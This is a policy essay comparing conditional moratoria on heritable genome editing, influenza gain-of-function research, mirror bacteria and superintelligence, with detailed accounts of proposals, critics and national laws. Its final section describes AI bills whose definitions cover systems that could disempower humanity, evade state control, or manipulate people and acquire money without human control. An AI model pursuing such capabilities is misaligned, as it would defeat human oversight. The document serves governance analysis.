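On 13 March 2019, less than four months after He Jiankui announced the birth of the twins, *Nature* published a proposal to turn the 2015 condition of societal consensus into a procedure. Its eighteen signatories, scientists and ethicists from seven countries, included Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and Paul Berg, who had helped to write the 2015 statement, and Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who had helped to develop CRISPR. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis et al., 2019) argued that people should have understood the 2015 statement as a worldwide halt, but that events had shown it to be inadequate. Scientists who apparently knew about the Chinese experiment had not done enough to stop it, later expert reports seemed to some readers to weaken the requirement for societal consensus, and countries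 had no mechanism for discussing whether to allow the practice.

The 2019 call for a global moratorium proposed that each government publicly promise to allow no clinical use of germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a government could extend the halt, make it permanent, or permit a particular use. Before permitting one, it would have to give notice and consult other countries, evaluate the use openly, and find a broad societal consensus for it at home. In effect, each country could opt out of the shared halt by completing these agreed steps.

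Laboratory research on eggs, sperm and embryos could continue as long as nobody transferred an edited embryo to a uterus. Somatic editing could continue too, because patients can consent to it.

### The steps in one imagined country

A country that made the promise in January 2020 might later want to help couples in which both partners have sickle-cell disease. Every child of such a couple would inherit the disease, so embryo testing could not help these couples or the deaf couples in Rebrikov's plan. Lander and colleagues thought that couples who could not be helped by testing were extremely rare but might present the strongest case for editing.

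Until January 2025 the country would approve no clinical use, including trials. Meanwhile, the participating governments would set up a coordinating body, perhaps under the World Health Organization. This body would appoint an international panel to report about every two years. One group on the panel would be mostly biomedical specialists, and another would be mostly people who work on the social and ethical questions.

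In January 2025 the government gives notice that it is considering this one use. For about the next two years, the coordinating body convenes discussions, and other countries can try to dissuade the government but cannot stop it.

The government also has to evaluate the proposal. It would ask medical questions, such as how often the edit goes wrong and whether the couples could instead use donor eggs or sperm, or adopt. The alternatives might have changed during the halt. BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines* mentions that by 2025 regulators in the United States and Britain had approved a gene therapy for people with sickle-cell disease. This weakens the case for editing embryos to prevent the disease. The government would also have to consider ethical questions, such as whether people with the disease would face more stigma and whether only rich couples could afford the procedure.

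Finally, the government has to determine whether there is broad societal consensus on whether to edit the germline at all and on whether this use is appropriate. Suppose that after many public meetings 68 per cent of adults approve, while the largest church and a disability organisation remain opposed. Lander and colleagues adopted Baylis's view of consensus, so a majority in a poll is not enough to establish it. They left the judgment to "national authorities", who already judge what their citizens think about other complicated issues. The government would comply with the proposal whether it declared that a consensus existed or that the opposition was too strong.

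If the government approved, doctors could start in early 2027, but only for sickle-cell disease. A clinic that wanted to prevent inherited deafness would have to wait for the government to repeat the notice, the consultation and the evaluation.

The proposal thus specified who would judge, which the 2015 statement had not done. But the judge would be the same government that had announced an interest in going ahead, and nobody outside the country could overrule it. The main protection against a hasty or convenient finding was scrutiny by other countries.

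### Why they rejected both regulation and a treaty

Lander and colleagues did not think regulators alone could decide whether to allow heritable genome editing. A drug regulator is usually charged with judging whether a treatment is safe and effective, and it has no authority to decide whether using it is wise. Britain dealt with this in 2015 by having Parliament decide on mitochondrial donation before the regulator licensed anyone, but many countries have no comparable arrangement.

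"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" also considers an international treaty that would ban all clinical uses, with a mechanism for lifting the ban for particular ones. It acknowledges that bans have been useful for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but calls the approach "too rigid" for germline editing, citing the failed attempt at a binding convention against human cloning. France and Germany had tried to secure a cloning convention that left research alone, as the paper's own proposal does, and failed, so exempting research might not be enough to secure a treaty on editing.

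The bigger difference between a treaty and a pledge is that, under a treaty, a country that wanted to proceed would need the others to agree that the condition for lifting the moratorium had been met. Lander and colleagues wanted countries to be free to reach different conclusions according to their history, culture and values. They expected a voluntary pledge to work because it would commit governments to openness and to policing conduct within their borders, and would expose any government that refused to make the pledge or broke it.

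Dratwa and Prainsack, in *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, found the emphasis on a voluntary pledge puzzling because moratoria can be binding law, as Israel's moratorium on cloning is. They could not tell whether the proposal meant laws that each state would be free to pass or self-regulation that nobody could enforce. The proposal appears to include some of each, because the signatories asked governments to make one promise and the profession to make another. Clinics, hospitals, research institutes and individual scientists would pledge not to start clinical germline editing without advance notice, full transparency and national approval, and to report any unsanctioned attempt they heard about.

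### Supporters and critics

The US National Institutes of Health supported the call, as the Spanish geneticist Lluís Montoliu noted in a post reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. He also observed that none of the scientists who had known of He Jiankui's work had signed. Jennifer Doudna, who had helped organise the first two summits, did not sign either. She preferred strict regulation and thought a moratorium would offer no route to responsible use. Most of this proposal described such a route, though her objection would be reasonable against an open-ended ban.

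The academies preferred to continue with the commission they had announced after the Hong Kong summit. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a call for a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Robert Lechler, president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, agreed that clinical use should remain prohibited, but called the word "moratorium" unhelpful and any fixed duration "largely arbitrary". The Wellcome Trust agreed with many of the principles but was not convinced that a moratorium was the best way to apply them.

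Other British critics thought the moratorium redundant. James Lawford Davies, a lawyer, pointed out that British law already allowed embryo editing for research and prohibited its clinical use, so a moratorium could only confuse people about what was allowed. This is true of Britain, but the proposal was meant mainly for places without such a law. Helen O'Neill of University College London claimed that a global ban already existed. She also feared that the word "moratorium" would frighten off funders, many of whom want research to lead to treatments. Her sharpest objection was that there had "never been a broad societal consensus about anything in any country". But the proposal let each government decide what counted as a consensus, so a country could meet the condition with much less agreement than O'Neill seems to have had in mind.

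Sarah Norcross, director of the British charity Progress Educational Trust, argued that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, and she is probably right. The promise to report unsanctioned work could have had more effect on the people he confided in, but the signatories did not say whom a worried colleague should contact.

Other critics wanted a permanent prohibition. Stop Designer Babies, a British campaign, argued that nobody had a medical need for the technology and called a permanent legal ban "the only proper solution". It saw the moratorium as a way of managing public opinion until people accepted the practice. Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, thought animal experiments had shown long ago that nobody could engineer embryos predictably. He expected the new framework to end in a consensus to "proceed with caution" on experiments that he thought nobody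 should ever do.

The Center for Genetics and Society wanted a binding ban too, but accepted a moratorium as the minimum. It complained that the call had three sections on technical, scientific and medical questions but only three paragraphs on social and ethical ones. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan wanted governments to add substantial penalties and to deny funding and patents to anyone who pursued heritable editing. Penalties would have made the pledge harder to disregard, but governments would have been more reluctant to make it.

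### Official reports without a pledge

The World Health Organization (WHO) accepted its expert committee's advice that clinical use would be "irresponsible at this time", according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. In July 2019, the WHO's director-general asked regulators to refuse further clinical work, which was probably the closest any international body came to declaring a global halt. But he did not ask governments to promise anything, and he did not set out steps for a country that wanted to proceed.

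The academies' International Commission published *Heritable Human Genome Editing* in September 2020. It advised against any pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones, and found that they could not yet do so. Its proposed path to clinical use limited the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child who was genetically their own. The commission wanted each country to hold an extensive societal dialogue before deciding whether to permit any use, but did not require the dialogue to end in agreement.

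The sickle-cell couples in the imagined country could therefore qualify under either scheme. But a government could follow the commission's advice by listening to its opponents and then overruling them, whereas the 2019 signatories wanted the government to find that a consensus existed. *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* collected responses from about three dozen experts, including Zhang and Sharon Terry, who had both signed the 2019 call. The experts supported some points, disputed others and identified omissions.

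The World Health Organization's 2021 governance framework covered fair access and public education as well as misconduct, and called for a review of progress after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, a paper on policy in Africa, found that no such review had appeared by the end of 2025.

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". They found that researchers had not shown it to be safe and effective and that the public debate was unfinished. They also left open whether the technology should be used at all, more clearly than the organisers in Hong Kong had. But they had no more power over governments than their predecessors.

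### The ten-year call of 2025

The three gene-therapy organisations asked for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, after a conference in Washington that March of scientists, bioethicists, religious figures and others, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine. ISCT (2025) gave three reasons: heritable editing had not been shown to be safe, it had few uses while other therapies were advancing quickly, and there was no "global ethical consensus".

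These organisations are harder to dismiss as opponents of genetic technology, because they represent many of the people who develop it. They also have an interest in the outcome, because their members work largely on somatic treatments, an alternative to editing embryos, and because another scandal over edited babies could damage the whole field's reputation. Their three reasons could still be right, and the first is close to what nearly every scientific body had found.

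Ten years is much longer than the halt proposed in 2019. A government that made the earlier pledge on the day of publication could have finished the fixed period in March 2024 and the notice period in March 2026, while the new term would run until 2035. The lack of a global consensus is also a broader obstacle than Lander and colleagues had in mind, since they required agreement only within the country that wanted to proceed.

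The organisations repeated their position in November 2025 because of what ISCT described as commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice. Smith and Hunt (2026) made much the same case in August 2026 in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in the medical journal JAMA for scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight, according to the local news report *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). More than seven years after the *Nature* proposal, experts were still asking for the kind of international structure it had described.

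No government is known to have made the pledge, and nobody set up the coordinating body that would have received it. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*, a 2026 analysis, finds that international governance still consists mainly of reports, recommendations and summit statements, which have practical effect only if national authorities act on them.

### What national laws prohibit

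Even without a pledge, most countries that have a policy on heritable editing prohibit it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) examined 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. The table below shows the breakdown for those 96 countries, as given in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the survey's co-authors.

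| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on this use | 18 | 56 |

Of the 106 countries surveyed, 28 had no policy on the practice, including ten with no relevant documents, and the survey did not cover the rest of the world. It counted guidelines and codes as well as laws, so some of the 70 prohibitions it found may be difficult to enforce in court. Summaries of the survey usually overstate these results. For example, a Guardian (2026) editorial said there was "already a worldwide legal prohibition" and that 70 countries had laws against the practice.

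The classifications are also open to dispute. The survey listed South Africa as having no relevant law, but Baylis and Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the survey, later argued that the country's National Health Act of 2003 prohibits heritable editing. One disputed country hardly affects the total, but it shows that a classification can depend on how a researcher reads an old law written without gene editing in mind.

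In the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, Marcy Darnovsky took the results as a sign that "a global agreement could be within reach". The first column of the table supports her, but the second is less encouraging, because 11 countries permit laboratory editing and 23 prohibit it in some form. A similar disagreement about research prevented a treaty on cloning. A treaty on editing would have a better chance if it covered only pregnancies, but countries that object to embryo research would have to agree to leave that subject out.

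Almost none of these prohibitions resulted from the 2019 call. When Lander and colleagues proposed the moratorium, they counted about 30 countries that already had laws against clinical use. The main practical difference between a national ban and their pledge is that a legislature can repeal a ban without telling other countries or asking whether its citizens agree.

### The opening in China's guidelines

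No country has used an opt-out, and as of November 2026 none had a law that explicitly permitted heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). But China and South Africa have each taken steps that look like preparation for one.

China's 2024 ethical guidelines, which rule out clinical germline editing for now, include a condition close to the one from 2015. According to the State Council of China's *China publishes ethical guidelines for human genome editing research*, officials may consider such research only once scientists understand the benefits, risks and alternatives, have dealt with safety and effectiveness, and "there is broad social consensus". A government thus wrote the societal condition into its own rules four years after the International Commission had asked only for dialogue.

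Xiaomei Zhai, an ethicist who helped write the guidelines, said in an interview that one aim was to "leave an opening" for future clinical research, BioNews reports. A conditional moratorium is supposed to leave such an opening, but this aim also means that the guidelines' wording doesn't prove official reluctance. Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since 2021, so a trial would probably also require a change in the law.

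### South Africa's withdrawn guidelines

South Africa came closer to preparing an opt-out, though it had never joined a moratorium. In May 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council adopted guidelines for research on heritable editing that included a route to clinical trials. According to *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025), research had to aim to prevent serious genetic disorders or give immunity to life-threatening diseases. Researchers also needed approval from an ethics committee and a minister, and would have to monitor any resulting children over the long term. The council did not explain how safe the technique had to be or on what grounds a minister should decide.

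It also consulted almost nobody outside the country's research ethics committees before it adopted the guidelines. Critics, including Baylis and Hasson, objected that South Africa was making way for genetically modified babies. In November 2024 the council's chair declared that heritable editing was illegal under South African law. A month later the national society of human geneticists held a forum and endorsed a moratorium. According to Thaldar and colleagues, four of the five panellists soon co-wrote an editorial against heritable editing, and the society invited no supporter of the guidelines onto the panel. The council withdrew the guidelines in 2025 and replaced them with a paragraph promising wider consultation.

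The legal dispute is about a section of the National Health Act that forbids people to manipulate genetic material, or to do things such as nuclear transfer, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". The critics read the ban on manipulating genetic material as applying whatever the purpose, which would make heritable editing a crime. Thaldar and colleagues answer that the words about cloning apply to both prohibitions, because otherwise IVF and ordinary DNA sequencing would be crimes too. They are defending a position they have held for years, but their argument on this point looks stronger than the critics'.

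They are less convincing when they blame the guidelines' collapse mainly on the critics' rhetoric. By their own account, the council left out geneticists, other researchers and the public, and they concede that consulting more widely would have made the guidelines more legitimate. A government following the 2019 steps would have announced its intention first and spent two years hearing the objections that the council heard only after it had acted.

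In a 2022 deliberative study, nearly all the participants accepted heritable editing to give children immunity to tuberculosis and HIV if it was safe and effective, and they firmly opposed using it for enhancement. The critics objected that the organisers had asked people to imagine a safe technique. This does limit what the study can show about a decision today, although anyone judging whether a use is appropriate has to set safety aside at some point. Nobody has run a nationally representative survey, so a South African government would have had little basis for declaring a consensus.

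The promised consultation began in October 2026 with a national dialogue in Pretoria. This time the speakers included Donrich Thaldar and Sheetal Soni, as well as Michèle Ramsay, a geneticist who had co-written the editorial against them. They reached no decision on whether to permit heritable editing. Thaldar proposed that South Africa treat it as part of the reproductive autonomy that the constitution protects, citing a recent court ruling that struck down a ban on choosing an embryo's sex for non-medical reasons. Thaldar and colleagues read that ruling to mean that the state may not prohibit a safe reproductive technology because some citizens think it immoral. If the courts agreed, the government could still require proof of safety before allowing heritable editing, but it probably could not require broad societal consensus.

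## Pauses on research with influenza viruses and mirror bacteria

A dangerous virus or bacterium that escaped from a laboratory could kill people anywhere, including in countries that had banned the research, whereas an edited embryo endangers one child and perhaps that child's descendants. Letting countries opt out of a moratorium, as proposed in 2019, would therefore leave everyone else exposed. Influenza researchers and the US government have halted experiments because of this danger. More recently, scientists have asked that nobody ever create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life.

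### The influenza pause of 2012

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government advisory committee, to review them. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage was unprecedented.

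On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, could name only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, credits the idea for the pause to Fouchier and Kawaoka, who were under review, and Paul Keim, the advisory board's chair, in *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

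The researchers wanted time to explain the public-health benefits of their work, describe their safety measures, and let governments and organisations review their policies. None of these aims required anyone to conclude that the experiments were safe or worth the risk. The researchers could achieve the first two by themselves, even if they persuaded no one.

They extended the pause when the 60 days ran out. About eight months later, three of the leading researchers called for work to resume, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The pause ended on 23 January 2013, when Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They cited a year of publications and meetings, new laboratory safety recommendations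 from the World Health Organization, and policy reviews in several countries.

The 40 signatories also told scientists not to restart in any country that had not yet decided on its conditions for the research. That ruled out work in the United States and US-funded work abroad. Kawaoka, who worked in both Wisconsin and Tokyo, helped to end the pause but still had to observe it in Wisconsin. In practice, the scientists judged whether the pause had served its purpose, and each government decided when work could resume.

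Experts still disagreed about whether the pause should end. One critic, quoted in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, accepted that there might one day be a "highly compelling rationale" for the experiments but had not seen one. Fouchier replied that US officials might need another one, two or three years, and asked, "So, how long do you want us to wait?" Richard Webby, another signatory, told reporters that there had been a lot of discussion and that the need for the pause had passed. But the discussion had evidently not changed the critic's mind.

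Fouchier and colleagues argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because H5N1 might evolve to spread between mammals in nature anyway. This argument holds only if the experiments would reduce that natural danger by more than a laboratory accident might add to it. Kawaoka believed they would, by leading to better surveillance and vaccines. Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* quotes him as saying, "The greater risk is not doing research."

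### The US funding pause and the rules that followed

In October 2014 the US government itself suspended funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the suspension in December 2017 because the Department of Health and Human Services had issued rules for deciding whether to fund such experiments, and it went back to judging proposals one at a time. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the principles behind the rules were reasonable but the review could be stronger. They also thought the government might not have settled the matter.

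In May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and a dispute over US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the White House required special review of a wider range of studies, as Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports. A year later President Trump ordered a new halt. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced in June 2025 that it would end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other such projects at least until a new policy took effect, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine.

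The new policy turned much of the suspension into a prohibition. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) announced that it would not fund any experiment that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen easier to transmit and recreating an extinct one. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, and the government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

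According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will lift once agencies have issued guidance and set up a new review body, and anyone can check whether they have done so. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned implementation date. Lifting the suspension will only allow a doubtful project to go before the review body, which must make sure that the project falls outside the prohibited category. The prohibition has no lifting condition, though the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

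Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work. A separate review body partly addresses Jonathan King's old complaint that NIH regulated the research it paid for. But the body is only partly independent, because the funding agencies will set it up and some of its members will be officials.

Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, was unsure what the policy would do, and said its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended to "put a chill" on all research connected with infectious disease. She also objected that researchers often do an experiment because they cannot predict what it will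 produce.

The projects already suspended partly support the charge that the definition is too broad. According to a Chinese translation of Reardon's report, published on the news site Huxiu, 40 of them remained on hold, and about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause the kind of sudden outbreak that started the controversy. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

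### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They argued that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium, and that many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to consume it. They could not rule out that such a bacterium would be invasive and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species,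 including humans.

Their condition for lifting the pause put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to go ahead. "Unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers", they wrote, nobody should create it. They recommended that research aimed at creating it "not be permitted", that funders publicly refuse to support it, and that governments consider controls on some precursors. They did not specify who would judge whether the evidence was compelling.

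The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had let scientists resume work if they found an adequate way to contain the new molecules. Adamala and colleagues explicitly rejected containment as a justification for building mirror bacteria. They argued that laboratory accidents happen even in high-containment facilities, and that once someone had built a mirror bacterium that could not survive outside the lab, another person could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

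The condition is demanding but may be possible to meet. Researchers could study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, for example, without making a whole organism. Adamala and colleagues proposed such studies mainly as preparation in case prevention failed, but the results could also show that the danger was smaller than they feared. It would be much harder to show how a mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or an ocean without releasing one.

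Several of the co-authors had once hoped to make mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before she turned against the idea, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* recounts. Most of the group had initially doubted that the risk was serious. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible than one from longstanding opponents of synthetic biology, though they gave up an ambition rather than a working experiment.

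They thought the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, suggests it might take 10 to 30 years.

### The response in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 group invited criticism and planned meetings for 2025. According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, an announcement on an astrobiology website, the hosts, including the National University of Singapore, would scrutinise the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. Researchers, funders and policymakers also signed a joint statement that nobody should create mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". This is slightly stricter than the original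 condition, because a risk can be severe without being extraordinary. Some signatories argued in *Think Global Health* that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough and that governments had to turn the warning into lasting policy.

The United States has gone some way towards this. A footnote in its July 2026 policy on dangerous research adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the work it will not fund. The footnote does not repeat the scientists' condition, so new evidence of safety would not automatically reopen the question. The policy covers only federal money, and as of that summer no government had passed a law against the research. In November, Glickstein was still describing policy discussions as "emerging".

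John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Glass had co-written the 2024 warning, so he was not neutral, but the published disagreement is mostly about what to do and when. Reardon found some scientists who thought a ban was premature. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect, partly because scientists have to decide where to draw the line. Mirror molecules could be useful medicines, and scientists can oppose mirror bacteria without opposing the molecules.

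### Why the influenza halts met more resistance

The influenza pause interrupted people who had laboratories, grants and finished papers, and who believed that their results would save lives. They agreed to stop for 60 days, and the pause would have lapsed if they had not extended it. The proposed halt on mirror bacteria drew much less opposition, even though it has no end date and would last until somebody produced evidence of safety. Few careers depended on making a mirror bacterium, and no company was selling one. The mirror-bacteria halt is therefore weak evidence that scientists will keep to a halt when the work is within reach. By 2026 the same federal policy denied funding to both kinds of research, which many microbiologists resented but the scientists who had warned about mirror life had asked for.

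The most common objection to both halts is that they delay useful work. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2026 policy would "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with infectious disease. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The policy does allow the development of essential vaccines and treatments, and research needed in a declared emergency gets a faster review, within 30 days. But researchers preparing for an outbreak have to start before an emergency is declared, when the faster review isn't available.

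This objection is weaker for mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could think of few benefits to making them, and wrote that chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror-molecule research not aimed at making an organism. They were a little more guarded about synthetic-cell research, which tries to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, and wrote that "much" of it does not directly enable a mirror bacterium. Some of it presumably does, so restrictions could eventually do real harm to the work of those laboratories.

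Critics can object that nobody knows how large the risks are. Adamala and colleagues conceded that their analysis was "necessarily uncertain", and it is a fairly weak claim that a disaster cannot be ruled out. Biologists could not rule one out in 1974 either, and no harm followed. Supporters of a pause can reply that a self-replicating organism could not be recalled once it had spread around the world, so even a small chance of this matters when the benefits are minor and available elsewhere. That argument seems sound for mirror bacteria today. It is less decisive for influenza, because the virus already exists and continues to evolve, and halting the experiments is also risky if they would help to prevent a pandemic.

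## Superintelligence bans from the 2025 statement to the bills of 2026

Unlike mirror bacteria, superintelligence already had developers committed to building it when the Future of Life Institute's statement called for a prohibition in October 2025. Politicians in London and Washington have since drafted bills that would prohibit it, but the bills omit both of the statement's conditions for lifting a prohibition.

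### Who signed the statement

The signatories were an unusual mixture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, they included eight Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and seven former members of Congress. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the release, and nearly 65,000 by the institute's next newsletter. On 29 January 2026, Baroness Foster told the House of Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

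These numbers are good evidence of wide concern but not of what scientists as a group believe, because the statement gave people no way to register disagreement. The Future of Life Institute presented it as a way to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. That modest aim may explain why the statement doesn't detail how a ban would end. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, so excluding company employees from a future count of scientists would remove some supporters of the ban as well as some opponents.

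### What supporters have said about judging the conditions

The organisers do not appear to have explained how anyone would recognise a scientific consensus. In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, by then the institute's president, asked every country to license AI systems in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Companies would have to guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems were "controllable and safe". He did not mention scientific consensus. Under a licensing scheme, a regulator judges each company's evidence, and other scientists need not agree with the verdict. Aguirre also demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but gave no condition for lifting the halt.

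In the same week, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". A panel like this could probably act as judge by reporting on whether researchers agreed about superintelligence, though Aguirre did not propose giving it that job.

Supporters have also restated the conditions in ways that change them. Foster told the Lords that the signatories wanted a prohibition until there was "scientific and public consensus", which is a stricter condition than public buy-in. Lord Clement-Jones, describing a related campaign for international "red lines" on AI, spoke of consensus on "how it can be done safely", whereas the 2025 wording requires consensus that it *will* be done safely. His version would be easier to satisfy, because researchers could agree on a safe method that no company intended to follow. Statements on embryo editing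 made a similar shift from "whether" to "how" between 2015 and 2018. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until people could weave wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely, but no laboratory test could show that the first of these conditions had been met.

Peers were most attracted to the precedent of the Warnock committee, which advised the British government on IVF and proposed the 14-day rule for embryo research. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, took the example from Baroness Harding. She had pointed out that researchers could keep embryos alive for only two days when the committee chose its limit, so the committee had dealt with the moral question before the technology arrived. Clement-Jones added that a Lords committee had recommended the same approach to AI eight years earlier, without result.

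Harding wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and Lord Tarassenko, who thought a moratorium unenforceable, supported the idea. He suggested that it consult people who disagree, including Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is far off. Such a commission could identify where the experts disagree and make recommendations without waiting for them to agree. It would have more difficulty producing anything like the 14-day rule, because a laboratory can comply with that rule by counting days, and nobody has an equally simple measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

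### The American bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the ban would be permanent, and the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) that the sponsors unveiled the legislation on 23 September.

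The condition for ending the pause resembles the one in the US policy on dangerous pathogens that July. Anyone could check whether the regulator existed and had published its rules, which is an advantage over requiring a consensus. But the pause could end without anyone showing that advanced AI was safe. Although the sponsors intend the rules to ensure safety, lax rules would also end the pause. A board of AI experts would advise the regulator, but the sponsors' summary gives the board no power to prolong the pause.

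The ban itself includes no condition for lifting it. Sanders said the American people and people throughout the world "must determine that future", but under a permanent ban they would get another say only if Congress chose to reconsider it.

The bill also sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than the 2025 statement. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A second definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The statement is about systems that outperform *all* humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. Some existing systems arguably meet the bill's first definition already, in which case the permanent ban would cover much of what the temporary pause was meant to cover.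 This matters because developers could face 20 years in prison, and their companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill. The draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, contains no condition for lifting the ban and no expiry date.

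The proposed ban defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state. It would cover any AI that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition avoids arguments about what counts as a cognitive task, but a court would have to decide what a system could do before the system had done it.

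Because of that difficulty, the bill also covers earlier stages of development. The Home Secretary would have to list four "precursor skills", the abilities to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technologies without meaningful human control. Deliberately trying to materially improve one of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

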